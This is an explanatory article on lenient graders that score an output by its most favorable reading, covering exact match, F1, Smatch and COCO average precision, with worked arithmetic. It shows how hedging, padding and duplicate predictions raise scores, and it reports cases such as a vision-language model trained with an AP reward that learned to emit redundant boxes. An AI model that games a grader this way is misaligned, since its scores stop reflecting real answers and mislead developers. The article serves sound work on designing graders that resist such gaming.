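# Graders that take the most favorable reading, and what models learn from them

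## What a lenient grader is and why it can be exploited

Programs that grade text, or other machine output such as graphs and segmented images, usually compare it with a reference, which is one or more correct answers prepared in advance. Researchers use the scores to rank systems. Developers of language models also use them as rewards in training, so that the model produces more of whatever scored well. One answer can take many forms. For example, "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, and a person asked for the capital of the Netherlands may write "Amsterdam" or "Amsterdam, though the government sits in The Hague". Many graders therefore look for the interpretation of an output that best fits the reference, and score that one.

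A lenient grader is a metric, program, person or model that scores an output by the most favorable of its possible readings or alignments. A reading is one way of interpreting an output as a definite answer. The longer answer about the Netherlands names two cities, so it has two readings for a program that only looks for city names. A grader that accepts any match would mark it right if either city were in the answer key. This hardly matters if the writer only wanted to add a detail, but it matters more in training, where outputs with several readings may score higher than outputs with one good reading, and the model gradually produces more of them. How often this happens and what prevents it are empirical questions.

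### The maximum and its alternatives

Write $y$ for the output, $r$ for the reference, $I(y)$ for the set of readings of $y$, and $s(i, r)$ for the score that reading $i$ earns against the reference. A lenient grader computes

$$R(y) = \max_{i \in I(y)} s(i, r).$$

Two other graders use the same readings and scores. One averages $s(i, r)$ over all readings. The other takes the minimum, like an examiner who gives the mark only if the answer is correct under every reading.

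Adding a possible reading to an output affects the three graders differently. The lenient grader takes the maximum score over all readings, so an extra reading can raise the score but never lower it. The average rises only if the new reading scores above the current average. The minimum stays the same or falls. Ambiguity therefore can't lower the score under a lenient grader unless something else penalizes it, such as a length penalty or a limit on the number of answers.

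A model can exploit a lenient grader in several ways. Hedging means giving several attempts or incompatible answers so that one is likely to match. Padding means adding material that may match the reference and loses little or no credit if it doesn't. Equivocation means using wording with more than one meaning so that the grader can credit the favorable one.

### References, readings and attempts

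Descriptions of metrics often use the words "maximum" and "any", but not always to mean the same thing. A grader can take the maximum over accepted references, over readings of one output, or over several attempts, and each choice creates different incentives.

Accepting any of several reference answers is a harmless form of leniency. In *SQuAD* (2016), a large set of reading-comprehension questions, the exact-match score counts a prediction as correct if it equals any one of the answers that people gave, ignoring punctuation and articles. Several references are useful because people often word the same answer differently. When *SQuAD* treats one person's answer as the prediction and the others as references, exact match is only 77.0 percent on the test set. Most of the mismatches came from inessential phrases, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", and few came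 from real disagreement about the answer.

Taking the best match over such a list doesn't reward hedging, provided the comparison is exact. The list is fixed before the model produces its output, and the grader compares each entry with the whole output. "Paris or Lyon" equals neither "Paris" nor "Lyon", so a model that writes both fails even if one of them is correct. When building the list, NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide for people who build graders for training, recommends storing legitimate aliases explicitly. It warns against open-ended synonym replacement, which can silently make different answers equal.

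When a grader considers several readings of one output, the output determines how many readings there are. A math grader has to find the answer in a page of working before it can compare it with the reference. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open language models, describes a scheme that tries to extract the answer in three different ways, because models often ignored the requested format. Switching to this scheme from a single expected format sometimes raised reported scores by up to 10 points. The sample code for symbolic mathematics in NVIDIA's guide can compare every expression found in the reference with every expression found in the output, and report equivalence if any pair agrees. This gives credit for correct but badly formatted work when an honest output has one final answer, but if an output contains five candidate answers, the grader scores it by the best of the five.

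One simple defense is to allow only one reading of a response. In its guide, NVIDIA recommends that the grading program use the last final-answer marker, so that it doesn't grade an intermediate result. A model that marks A, then B, then C as its final answer gets credit only if C is correct. NVIDIA also recommends that developers test their graders on ambiguous answers and on outputs with several final-answer markers, because these cases are on the boundary between accepted variation and error.

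In the remaining case, the model makes several separate attempts and the grader keeps the best, as in pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if any of K attempts is correct. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), a paper on training models to give sets of answers, notes that when a question has one correct answer, the reward for a set of candidates in a single output is equivalent to a pass@K objective.

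Developers can also choose a reward of this form deliberately. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) trains models to produce diverse answers for a later search, and its reward is the maximum score among the numbered answers in one output. The prompt requests a fixed number of answers, $m$, and the program ignores everything after the first $m$. The paper also removes duplicates during training. This doesn't affect its own reward, since repeating an answer cannot raise a maximum, but a rival method in the same experiments adds up the scores and would otherwise reward repetition. Listing answers is no longer a way around the task, because the developer asked for the list and fixed its length.

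### One model, three answers

Suppose a question has a one-word answer, and a model gives the candidates A, B and C accurate probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Over many such questions, A is right half the time. The model can write one, two or all three of these words, and the grader determines which option is best.

Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, give a formula that covers the usual graders at once. If the model names a set of $s$ answers, the set earns nothing when it lacks the truth and earns $g(s)$ when it contains it. The expected score is then

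$$g(s) \times P(\text{the truth is in the set}).$$

The function $g$ sets the penalty for hedging. The penalty depends only on the size $s$ of the set of answers, so the best set of a given size always consists of the $s$ most probable answers. Here we need to check only "A", "A, B" and "A, B, C" instead of all seven possible sets.

| Grader | $g(s)$ | "A" | "A, B" | "A, B, C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
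| Contains the answer | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Word-level F1 | 2/(1 + s) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Average reading | 1/s | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Exact match | 1 if s = 1, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

If a grader checks only whether the output contains the correct answer, a model can get a perfect score by listing every answer it can think of. The score then doesn't show which answer the model would pick. An exact-match grader, or one that takes the worst reading, would give the list no credit, so the model does best by naming only the answer it thinks is most likely. A grader that averages over the possible readings also favors a single answer, but less strongly.

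F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the output that matches the reference) and recall (the share of the reference that the output covers), so it is high only when both are high. With a one-word reference, a list of $s$ words that includes the right one has recall 1 and precision $1/s$, so its F1 is $2/(1+s)$. On average, naming A alone scores 0.5, naming A and B scores $0.8 \times 2/3$, or about 0.53, and naming all three scores $1 \times 2/4$, or 0.5. F1 penalizes extra words, but this model still scores higher by naming two words than one.

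Small details of the scoring program can reverse that result. *SQuAD*'s version of F1 ignores punctuation, so "A, B" counts as two words and scores higher than a plain "A". But it does count "or", so the natural hedge "A or B" is three words long and scores $0.8 \times 2/4 = 0.4$, lower than a plain "A".

Mortier and colleagues would not consider the second answer a fault. Their example is a doctor, who may find a short list of possible diseases more useful than one uncertain diagnosis, because only the diseases on the list need further investigation. For this purpose they reject both the "contains" rule, which doesn't penalize size, and the $1/s$ rule, under which a single guess is always among the best choices. They want a penalty between the two, like F1's. But someone who asked for a country's capital and received two cities would consider the second answer a fault. Whether F1 is too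 lenient therefore depends on whether the task calls for a set of answers or a single one.

### When one more item raises F1

The example follows a general rule. Let $H$ be the expected number of hits, that is, items in the output that also occur in the reference, and let $N$ be the number of items in the output plus the number in the reference. If the length of the reference is known, expected F1 is $F = 2H/N$. Now add one item whose chance of matching is $p$. The expected hits become $H + p$ and the total becomes $N + 1$, so the score rises when

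$$\frac{2(H+p)}{N+1} > \frac{2H}{N},$$

which simplifies to $p > H/N$, or $p > F/2$. An extra item raises expected F1 exactly when its chance of matching exceeds half the current F1.

In the example, naming only A gives an expected F1 of 0.5. Adding another answer raises that score only if its probability of being correct is above 0.25. B's probability is 0.3, so adding it raises expected F1 to 0.53 and the threshold to about 0.27. C's probability is 0.2, so adding it too would lower the score. For one-word answers, adding a second answer raises expected F1 if it is more than half as probable as the first. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two answers therefore scores best by naming only the first. Under F1, hedging doesn't help when a model is confident, and the incentive to hedge grows as the model becomes less certain.

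The rule applies to individual words, even when they are only part of an answer. Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability each to "King's College London" and "King's College Cambridge" as the place where someone studied. Answering "King's College London" gives an expected F1 of about 0.83, because two of its three words match even if the right answer is Cambridge. Answering "King's College London Cambridge", which names no institution, gives about 0.86.

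Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the corresponding result for programs that assign labels to many items. When the predicted probabilities are accurate, the rule that maximizes F1 labels an item positive if its probability is at least half the highest achievable F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold never exceeds 0.5, and for a weak classifier it is far lower. They also showed that a classifier that cannot tell its items apart, and so gives each the same probability, maximizes F1 by labeling every item positive, however rare positives are. Similarly, if a question has one correct answer and a model has ten equally likely candidates, it scores 0.1 on average by naming one and 0.18 by listing all ten.

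Lipton and colleagues found this troubling even without reinforcement learning. Their case study labeled medical articles with terms from a vocabulary of 26,853. It showed that if a classifier has lost the useful evidence about a rare term, tuning it for F1 averaged over terms will make it assign that term frequently. The classifier has no capacity for strategy, and its padding follows from the metric alone.

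F1 is still used as a reward. In *PiCA*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions with a search engine, and part of the reward was the final answer's highest F1 against any accepted reference. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, their smaller model reached 0.514 on F1 and 0.400 on exact match. That gap alone is not evidence of hedging. The human answers in *SQuAD* scored 86.8 percent on F1 and 77.0 percent on exact match, and "monsoon trough" scored against the longer phrase earns 0.67 on F1 and zero on exact match.

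### How a score becomes a habit

A metric that only ranks finished systems can be somewhat too generous without doing much damage. The same generosity can do more harm in training, where the scores change the model itself. The model being trained is called the policy, treated as a probability distribution over outputs. The verifier is the program or model that decides whether an output earns reward. Training a model on rewards from an automatic check of its answers is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* introduced. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the policy produces a group of outputs, 64 in that paper's experiments, and the grader scores each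 one. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages that output. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this makes the model's outputs more like the answers marked correct and less like the rest.

Suppose the A/B/C model produces eight outputs for each question. Four name A, two name B, one names C, and one lists all three. Under the "contains" rule, the list always earns 1. When A is right, five of the eight outputs earn the reward, so the average is 0.625 and the list scores 0.375 above it. The list scores 0.625 above average when B is right and 0.75 above when C is right. Weighted by how often each case occurs, and without dividing by the standard deviation, the list's advantage is 0.525. The advantage of "A", the model's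 best single answer, is only 0.025, so training reinforces the list much more strongly than "A". With an exact-match grader and the same eight outputs, the list scores 0.35 below average and "A" scores 0.15 above.

A model can learn to exploit a lenient grader without representing the grader or planning against it, but at least one of its sampled outputs must contain a list of answers. If the policy never hedges, training has no hedging to reinforce, and the model's answers may simply improve despite the lenient grading.

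In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. *DeepSeekMath* had similarly noted that training methods in general use the reward signal as if it were fully reliable, although nobody can guarantee that it is. Whether an accepted list is a false positive depends on what the developer meant to reward. A list that contains the answer is correct if the task was to find it, but if the task was to commit to one answer, every such list is an error that the "contains" rule accepts.

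Still, there are serious reasons to be lenient. Correct answers come in many forms, and a strict verifier withholds reward from good work. Gupta and Joshi find that the rule-based checkers common in mathematics err mostly in this direction, which somewhat impairs learning. Strictness can also distort what a model learns. In one experiment they describe, a policy learned to answer in Chinese because the checker was rejecting correct answers in English. NVIDIA's guide warns against both rules that reject valid answers and rules that accept wrong ones, and recommends the narrowest rule that still covers every valid answer. That is sensible advice, but to follow it the developer has to know how permissive a rule is. The obvious way to find out is to run the grader on a sample of outputs and count its mistakes.

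Almost all the error rates in Gupta and Joshi's survey come from fixed samples of this sort, but the outputs a verifier grades during training change as the policy does. Its error rate in training can therefore be very different from its error rate on a fixed sample. For example, on a thousand one-word answers, the "contains" rule always agrees with exact match and makes no false positives. But it also accepts every list that includes the answer, and testing it on a sample without lists doesn't reveal this.

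## Best-match metrics for meaning graphs and for image segmentation

A metric's definition shows which additions to an output would raise its score, which a sample of past outputs does not. Two widely used metrics treat such additions differently. Smatch compares graphs of sentence meaning, and average precision scores programs that find and outline the objects in an image. Both match the prediction to the reference generously, but Smatch then lowers the score for everything in the prediction that is left unmatched, while average precision often does not.

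### How Smatch compares two graphs

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is a notation for writing the meaning of a sentence as a graph. Nodes stand for entities and events, and labeled edges for the relations between them. A program called a parser produces the graph from a sentence. Smatch, which Cai and Knight introduced in 2013, became the standard way to compare a parser's graph with a human annotator's.

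Smatch treats each graph as a set of triples, each of which either gives a node's concept or links two nodes. The sentence "the boy wants to go" needs six triples, because the boy is both the one who wants and the one who goes. Below, ARG0 marks the one who acts, ARG1 marks what he wants, and the numbers identify word senses. The predicted graph lacks the last relation, so it doesn't show who is going.

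| Reference | Prediction |
|---|---|
| (w, instance, want-01) | (x, instance, want-01) |
| (b, instance, boy) | (y, instance, boy) |
| (g, instance, go-02) | (z, instance, go-02) |
| (w, ARG0, b) | (x, ARG0, y) |
| (w, ARG1, g) | (x, ARG1, z) |
| (g, ARG0, b) | missing |

The letters are variables, which do nothing except tell nodes apart. Smatch therefore has to decide which predicted variable corresponds to which reference variable. There are six ways to pair three variables with three others. Pairing x with w, y with b and z with g matches five triples. The other pairings match two, one, one, zero and zero. (The one with two matches treats the predicted wanting as the reference's going, and gains a relation because the boy does both.) Smatch keeps the pairing with the most matches. In notation close to that of Opitz (2023), in *SMATCH++*, a revised version of the metric, let $a$ be the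 set of predicted triples and $b$ the set of reference triples. Then

$$M = \max_{\text{map}} |a^{\text{map}} \cap b|, \qquad P = \frac{M}{|a|}, \qquad R = \frac{M}{|b|},$$

where $a^{\text{map}}$ is the predicted set after the renaming. The final score is the F1 of precision $P$ and recall $R$. In the example $M$ is 5, precision is 5/5 and recall is 5/6, so F1 is 10/11, or about 0.91. The usual program also adds a triple for the root of the graph, which *SEMA* (2019), a proposal for a stricter metric, criticizes as a distortion. With that extra triple the score would be 12/13, or 0.92.

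Taking the maximum over matchings of variable names is mostly justified, because the search only undoes an arbitrary choice of names. A parser that writes x where the annotator wrote w has made no mistake. The names carry no information about the sentence, so a parser can't use them to hedge.

The one-to-one rule limits the search's leniency by letting each predicted variable correspond to at most one reference variable, and vice versa. If the parser adds a second node for the boy, only one of the two can match, and the leftover triple lowers precision to 5/6 and the score from 0.91 to 0.83. Without the rule, every copy of a correct node could match the same reference node, so a parser could offset its errors by repeating correct nodes.

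### Searching for the best mapping

Two graphs with 15 variables each allow more than a trillion complete mappings, so the usual program uses hill-climbing instead of trying them all. It starts from some mapping, considers every reassignment of one variable and every swap of two, makes the change that adds the most matches, and stops when no change helps. In the example above, hill-climbing from either of the pairings with no matches reaches the best one in two swaps. In a larger graph, it can stop at a mapping that no single change improves, even though a better one exists. The program therefore restarts several times from random mappings.

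Opitz compares hill-climbing with integer linear programming, an exact method. The exact method has a variable for every possible pair of nodes, which equals 1 if the two correspond and 0 if they don't. It then finds the assignment with the most matching triples in which each node has at most one partner. Over six parsers and 1,371 test graphs, it found 218,072 matching triples, and the hill-climber found about 99.8 percent as many. With the exact method, the parsers' scores rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points on a scale of 100, their order stayed the same, and evaluating a parser took 98 seconds instead of 50. A hill-climber can err only by missing matches, so its errors make Smatch slightly too strict.

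*SemBleu* (2019) proposes a metric without this search. It replaces each variable with its concept, extracts short paths from both graphs, and compares the two collections of paths with a formula from machine translation. In *AMR Similarity Metrics from Principles*, Opitz, Parcalabescu and Frank (2020) tested SemBleu and Smatch against seven principles, including that only equivalent graphs should get a perfect score, and found that dropping the search did not make the metric less lenient. SemBleu gave a perfect score to two graphs that differ in whether a man sees himself or another man, because without variables the two men are the same word. It also violated symmetry, since swapping prediction and reference changed its score for more than 80 percent of graph pairs, by 3.2 points on average. For Smatch, the figures were under 10 percent and 0.1 points.

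### Where Smatch is too strict and too generous

Some of Smatch's known faults are false negatives. The AMR guidelines let annotators express certain relations either as an edge or as a node with its own edges. When Opitz rewrote the same reference graphs both ways and compared the two versions, they scored only 73.8 out of 100 on Smatch despite having identical meaning. He proposes converting both graphs to one form before scoring them.

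Smatch also gives no credit for near-synonyms. In an example from Opitz and colleagues, it rates the graph for "the cat sprints" as no closer to "the kitten runs" than to "the giraffe sleeps". Their variant, S²match, gives partial credit when two concepts have similar word vectors (lists of numbers computed from how people use the words). Two annotators examined 100 graph pairs that scored higher under S²match. They agreed that the newly matched concepts were similar or extremely similar in 68 percent of cases, such as "km" and "kilometer", and dissimilar in 25 percent.

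Other faults make the scoring too lenient. Some parsers produce the same triple twice, or give one node two concepts, as if it were both a boy and a girl. Opitz reports that the original Smatch program discards the second concept but keeps duplicate triples. SMATCH++ instead removes the duplicates, which have no clear meaning, and keeps second concepts because some notations allow them. A second concept then counts as an extra triple and lowers precision. Both were so rare in his data that neither choice changed the results noticeably, though nothing in that comparison encouraged parsers to produce more of them.

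A more basic objection is that the search doesn't distinguish real correspondences from coincidences. Zeman and Gamba (2026), in *Word Alignment-Based Evaluation of Uniform Meaning Representations*, point out that Smatch pairs as many nodes as it can, even clearly unrelated ones, and counts a match whenever they happen to share an attribute. In their example, the best mapping between two annotations of "You are the manager of the business" equates the person "you" in one with the speaker in the other, because both nodes have the concept "person".

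Zeman and Gamba instead pair nodes that annotators have linked to the same words of the sentence, and pair the remaining nodes only if their concepts are identical. On 209 English sentences with rather poor automatic graphs, Smatch gave an F1 of 32.4 and the new method 25.1. Smatch paired all 1,501 predicted nodes, and the new method paired 1,157. One of the researchers examined 203 nodes that the new method had left unpaired in one document, and judged that 82 percent of them were rightly unpaired and the rest should have had a partner. The seven-point gap therefore arises partly because Smatch credits accidental matches and partly because the new method is too strict. The problem is probably smaller for good parsers, since most of their nodes have a true counterpart.

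Finally, all triples have the same weight. If the sentence were "the boy does not want to go", the reference would have a seventh triple for the negation, and a parser that left it out would still score 12/13, or 0.92. In *Better Smatch = Better Parser?*, Opitz and Frank (2022) studied two strong parsers whose scores were about as high as agreement between human annotators. They found that the parsers often made small errors of this sort that badly distorted the meaning.

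### When an extra relation pays

Smatch's precision term lowers the score of a padded graph, but adding an uncertain triple can still be worthwhile. A complete graph for "the boy wants to go" scores 12/13, or 0.923, with one wrong triple added, and 0.909 with one triple missing instead. Because an omission lowers the score slightly more than an addition, a parser should lean toward including uncertain triples.

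Suppose a parser assigns probability 1 to the first five triples and 0.5 to each of two labels for the last relation. Leaving the relation out scores 0.909. Choosing one label scores either 1 or 0.833 with equal probability, which averages 0.917. Writing both labels always scores 0.923. This is because adding an item raises expected F1 if its chance of matching exceeds half the current score. A parser that scores 0.83 therefore gains by including any triple with a better than 42 percent chance of being right.

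Martínez Lorenzo, Huguet Cabot and Navigli (2023), in *AMRs Assemble!*, found this hedge in Graphene, an algorithm that merges the graphs of several parsers by voting. In their example, the parsers' vote on how "premiere" relates to "movie" is tied, so Graphene keeps both relations, although one of them breaks the rules of AMR at that point. The merged graph scores higher than the parse that had only the wrong relation. The researchers wrote a program to check graphs for this and other structural violations. On 1,898 test graphs, the five single parsers each produced between 33 and 104 corrupted graphs, while the two versions of Graphene produced 374 and 260. Both versions still had Smatch scores about a point above the parsers' average.

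The same experiments show that the extra point didn't depend on corrupting graphs. Martínez Lorenzo and colleagues trained a merging model on the sentence together with the candidate graphs, and it matched the better version of Graphene's Smatch score of 83.8 with only 6 corrupted graphs. Graphene's hedging on tied votes came from a voting rule that people designed, not from training to maximize a reward.

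In *Rewarding Smatch*, Naseem, Shah and colleagues (2019) ran a more demanding test by training a parser directly on Smatch. They first trained the parser on human annotations. Then, for each sentence, the parser produced its default graph and a randomly sampled one. Training made the sampled graph more likely if it had the higher Smatch score and less likely if it had the lower score. The parser's overall score rose from 73.6 to 75.5. Its score for negation rose by 3 points and its score for concepts by 1 point.

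Naseem and colleagues report no exploitation of the metric. The one marked decline, from 59 to 56, was in the score for reentrancies, where a node takes part in several relations, like the boy who both wants and goes. The drop may be chance, since the table reports only the best of five training runs for each version, or it may have occurred because such relations make up a small share of the triples the reward counts. The researchers give only F1 scores, without separate precision and recall, and didn't count contradictory or surplus relations, so they could have missed a mild tendency to add doubtful triples. But a parser had little to gain from adding many such triples, because a triple with a low chance of matching lowers the reward.

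### How average precision ranks predictions

An instance segmentation program marks each object in an image with a mask, the set of pixels the object covers. It also gives each object a category and a confidence score. To compare a mask with a reference mask, the evaluator divides the number of pixels they share by the number of pixels in at least one of them. This overlap runs from 0 to 1.

For each category, the evaluator sorts the predictions from the whole image collection by confidence and goes down the list. A prediction is a true positive if its overlap with a reference object reaches a set threshold and no earlier prediction has claimed that object. Otherwise it is a false positive. Each step down the list gives a new precision and a new recall, and average precision (AP) is roughly the area under the curve that these points draw. *DART* (2024), which describes a system for object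 detection, gives the formula that goes with COCO, a standard image collection:

$$\tilde p(r) = \max_{r' \ge r} p(r').$$

At each level of recall, the evaluator uses the best precision found at that level or higher. It averages this value over 101 recall levels from 0 to 1, and then over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The mean over all categories is often called mAP.

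A false positive reduces precision only at its own rank and below. Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond mAP*, illustrate this with ten reference objects and ten predictions, one of which is wrong. If the wrong prediction has the highest confidence, AP is 0.81. If it has the lowest, AP is 0.90, the same as if the program had never made it. They consider it desirable that confident mistakes lower the score more than less confident ones. The problem is that the least confident mistakes don't lower it at all, while a low-confidence prediction that turns out right raises it. Removing predictions from the bottom of the list can therefore never raise AP.

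For example, a program might predict two masks for the only object in an image collection. The first has an overlap of 0.72, and the second, which is much fainter, has an overlap of 0.82.

| Overlap threshold | AP, first mask only | AP, both masks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 (five thresholds) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 and 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 (three thresholds) | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all ten | 0.50 | 0.60 |

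At the five lowest thresholds, the first mask matches the object. The duplicate is then a false positive, but it doesn't lower the score because recall has already reached 1. At 0.75 and 0.80, the first mask fails and the duplicate succeeds. One of the two predictions is right, so precision is one half, and the program gets half credit where it would have had none. If the duplicate had been the worse mask, the score would have stayed at 0.50.

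Under F1, by contrast, adding the second mask to the first lowers the score. The two together score 0.67 at each of the seven thresholds up to 0.80, which averages 0.47 over all ten, while the first mask alone averages 0.50. A program that could tell which mask was better would have done best by submitting only that one, which scores 0.70 under either metric.

In a real collection, the ranking mixes predictions from all images, so a duplicate in the middle of the list slightly lowers the precision at every true positive below it. A duplicate with very low confidence has less effect because few true positives rank below it.

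### Hedged predictions in segmentation systems

Jena and colleagues call such low-confidence extras hedged predictions and distinguish two kinds. In spatial hedging, a program gives several slightly different masks for one object. In category hedging, it gives one mask several names, such as "chair" and "couch". The researchers found a great deal of both in leading systems.

Most segmentation programs generate many overlapping candidates and then apply non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the most confident candidate for each object and deletes its near-copies. Newer, soft versions only lower the copies' confidence, and the confidence cut-off for discarding predictions can be as low as 0.001. When Jena and colleagues switched one model from strict to soft NMS, it gained 5 true positives and 286 false positives, and AP didn't penalize the new errors. For SOLOv2, another change of NMS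 method raised AP for airplanes by one point and tripled the false positives.

In both comparisons the network's weights stayed the same, so the additional hedging came from the designers' choice of post-processing. DETR, which makes 100 proposals per image, is an even plainer case. Its designers reported that AP rose by 2 points when they replaced every "background" prediction with the second most likely category, which means that the output lists 100 objects for every image.

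The duplicates also come partly from the trained weights. Jena and colleagues note that the usual training method assigns the same object to several neighboring positions in the image, and so teaches the network to propose it several times. The extra proposals serve as a backup in case the central position misses the object, and lenient post-processing fails to remove them. None of these systems learned from AP as a reward, but researchers compared designs by AP and kept the ones that scored well, which can have a similar effect over several years.

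To measure hedging directly, Jena and colleagues propose two metrics. Duplicate Confusion links predictions of the same category whose masks overlap by at least a chosen amount. If $\tau_i$ is the confidence of prediction $i$, and $c_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between $i$ and $j$, then for $m$ predictions

$$DC = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{\tau_j\, c_{ij}}{\tau_i}.$$

The connection strength $c_{ij}$ between two masks is the confidence of the least confident prediction on the best path between them. For two overlapping masks with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, $c_{ij}$ is 0.1 and the formula gives 0.46. A single mask gives 0. Dividing by $\tau_i$ keeps low-confidence duplicates from adding almost nothing to the sum. Since the formula doesn't use the reference, a program that predicts nothing gets a perfect 0, so the measure is only useful alongside others. The second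 metric, Naming Error, pairs each prediction with the reference object it overlaps most, ignoring categories, and counts the wrong names per object.

The researchers also built a stricter form of NMS, which uses a separate map of each pixel's probable category. It marks the pixels of each accepted mask as used on that map, and discards any later mask that covers too few unused pixels of its own category. The table compares systems of similar size on COCO. Higher is better for AP and F1, and lower is better for the two new metrics.

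| System | AP | F1 | Duplicate Confusion | Naming Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QueryInst | 41.0 | 19.9 | 10.9 | 2.64 |
| SOLOv2 | 39.0 | 21.6 | 63.1 | 1.05 |
| Mask R-CNN | 38.6 | 41.7 | 62.6 | 0.56 |
| SOLOv2 as modified by Jena and colleagues | 37.4 | 45.9 | 1.9 | 0.57 |

The order by AP is the exact reverse of the order by F1. QueryInst comes first on AP and gives each object more than two wrong names on average. Removing the hedges from SOLOv2 lowers its AP by 1.6 points and more than doubles its F1. The figures also expose a weakness in Duplicate Confusion, the new metric, which evidently doesn't track the number of false positives. Mask R-CNN does far worse on it than QueryInst, although Mask R-CNN has twice the F1 and, according to the paper's text, does relatively little spatial hedging.

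How much hedging matters depends on how the predictions are used. Someone who discards everything below a confidence of 0.5 will never see most of the extras, and they may be useful in a search tool, as a short list of diagnoses can be to a doctor. Hedging is a bigger problem for someone counting the objects in a picture. In a test with ten identical nails per image, SOLOv2 scored nearly 97 out of 100 on AP at the 0.50 threshold, but its F1 was 0.47 on a scale of 0 to 1. With the new NMS, its AP rose to 98 and its F1 to 0.99.

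*Beyond mAP* seems to have drawn no published rebuttal, and there is little sign that others have adopted its two metrics. *SAM 3* (2025), the report on a large segmentation model, uses neither. For instance segmentation, it reports AP and a variant of F1, which at least makes surplus predictions visible.

### Average precision as a reward

In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a model whose weights learned to hedge from an AP reward, a case missing from the segmentation studies. They used GRPO to train a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to draw boxes around the objects named in a prompt. Boxes are simpler than masks, but AP works the same way for both. Each prompt named some objects that were in the image and one to three that weren't. The reward was the AP for that one image.

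The standard COCO program ignores a category if the reference for the image has no object of that kind. If the prompt lists a dog and an umbrella but the picture shows only a dog, boxes predicted for umbrellas do not lower the score. The model learned to predict every category in the prompt, and its outputs filled with redundant boxes, many of them exact copies. The outputs grew much longer when training had no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

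On a COCO test in which every prompt named all 80 categories, the trained model scored 11.8 on AP, down from 14.2 before training. The metric was the same, but here it covered the whole collection, so detecting a nonexistent umbrella in one image could lower the score for umbrellas across all the images. Shen and colleagues also gave every box a confidence of 1 in these tests, so wrong boxes couldn't be ranked below the correct ones, where they wouldn't have lowered the score.

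Their remedy was to multiply the reward by

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\text{number of reference boxes}}{\text{number of predicted boxes}}\right).$$

Two predictions for one object now halve the reward. In the example with two masks, the score would drop from 0.60 to 0.30, well below the 0.50 for a single mask. With this factor the trained model reached 21.1 on the COCO test. Its precision was 67 percent and its recall 44 percent, against 46 and 33 percent for the model with the plain AP reward, so the padding hadn't helped that model find more objects. The factor does leave some room for guessing, since extra boxes aren't penalized until their number exceeds the number of real objects. Shen and colleagues also note that a model trained to avoid surplus boxes may leave out a correct one.

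An earlier experiment used a smaller penalty and had a better result. In *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a detector on a reward that gave one point for each object found and subtracted 0.3 for each box that matched an object already found. The detector also learned, from a separate training signal, to estimate how accurate its boxes were. AP rose from 39.2 to 54.3, and the researchers saw no significant divergence between the reward and AP during training. This is good evidence that the reward served its stated goal, but weaker evidence against hedging, because the reward did not penalize boxes that matched no object, and AP may not penalize them either. For a related segmentation task, the same team subtracted 0.3 for every unmatched segment. The official score for that task, which penalizes surplus segments, rose from 43.1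 to 46.1, and on inspection the trained model seemed better at avoiding incoherent predictions.

Later designers of such rewards have often included a penalty or a block of this kind. *HOI-R1* (2025), on detecting how people interact with objects, records the boxes already given and gives no reward for a duplicate, expressly to prevent reward hacking. *Artemis* (2025) matches predictions to reference boxes one to one, as Smatch does with variables, and lowers the reward when the number of boxes is wrong. Reinforcement learning can even remove duplicates that came from ordinary training. In *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025), a model trained only to imitate examples repeated boxes significantly more often than the version trained further with GRPO.

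## Scoring the best of several attempts: traffic forecasts and pass@k

The segmentation programs and box detectors put all their guesses into one output, so a grader can penalize surplus guesses. A model can also spread its guesses over several outputs, each with one answer. If the grader keeps only the best of these, the model still gains by varying its answers, even though no single output contains a hedge. Researchers have worked out how much variation helps, both for traffic forecasts and for problems whose answers a program can check.

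### The closest of N forecasts

A self-driving car has to predict where the cars and pedestrians around it will be in a few seconds. The same situation can continue in several ways, since a car at a junction may go straight or turn. If a network makes one forecast and training penalizes its distance from the real path, the network tends to learn a path between the two, which no driver would take. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, study a popular remedy, called the variety loss or minimum-over-N loss. The network makes $N$ forecasts by drawing independently from its own distribution, and training counts only the closest one:

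$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{1 \le i \le N} \lVert x^* - x_i \rVert\right],$$

where $x^*$ is the real path and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the forecasts. The other $N-1$ forecasts cost nothing, however far off they are.

Thiede and Brahma proved that the distribution with the lowest loss is roughly the square root of the true distribution of paths, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A network that minimizes this loss therefore predicts rare paths too often and common ones too seldom.

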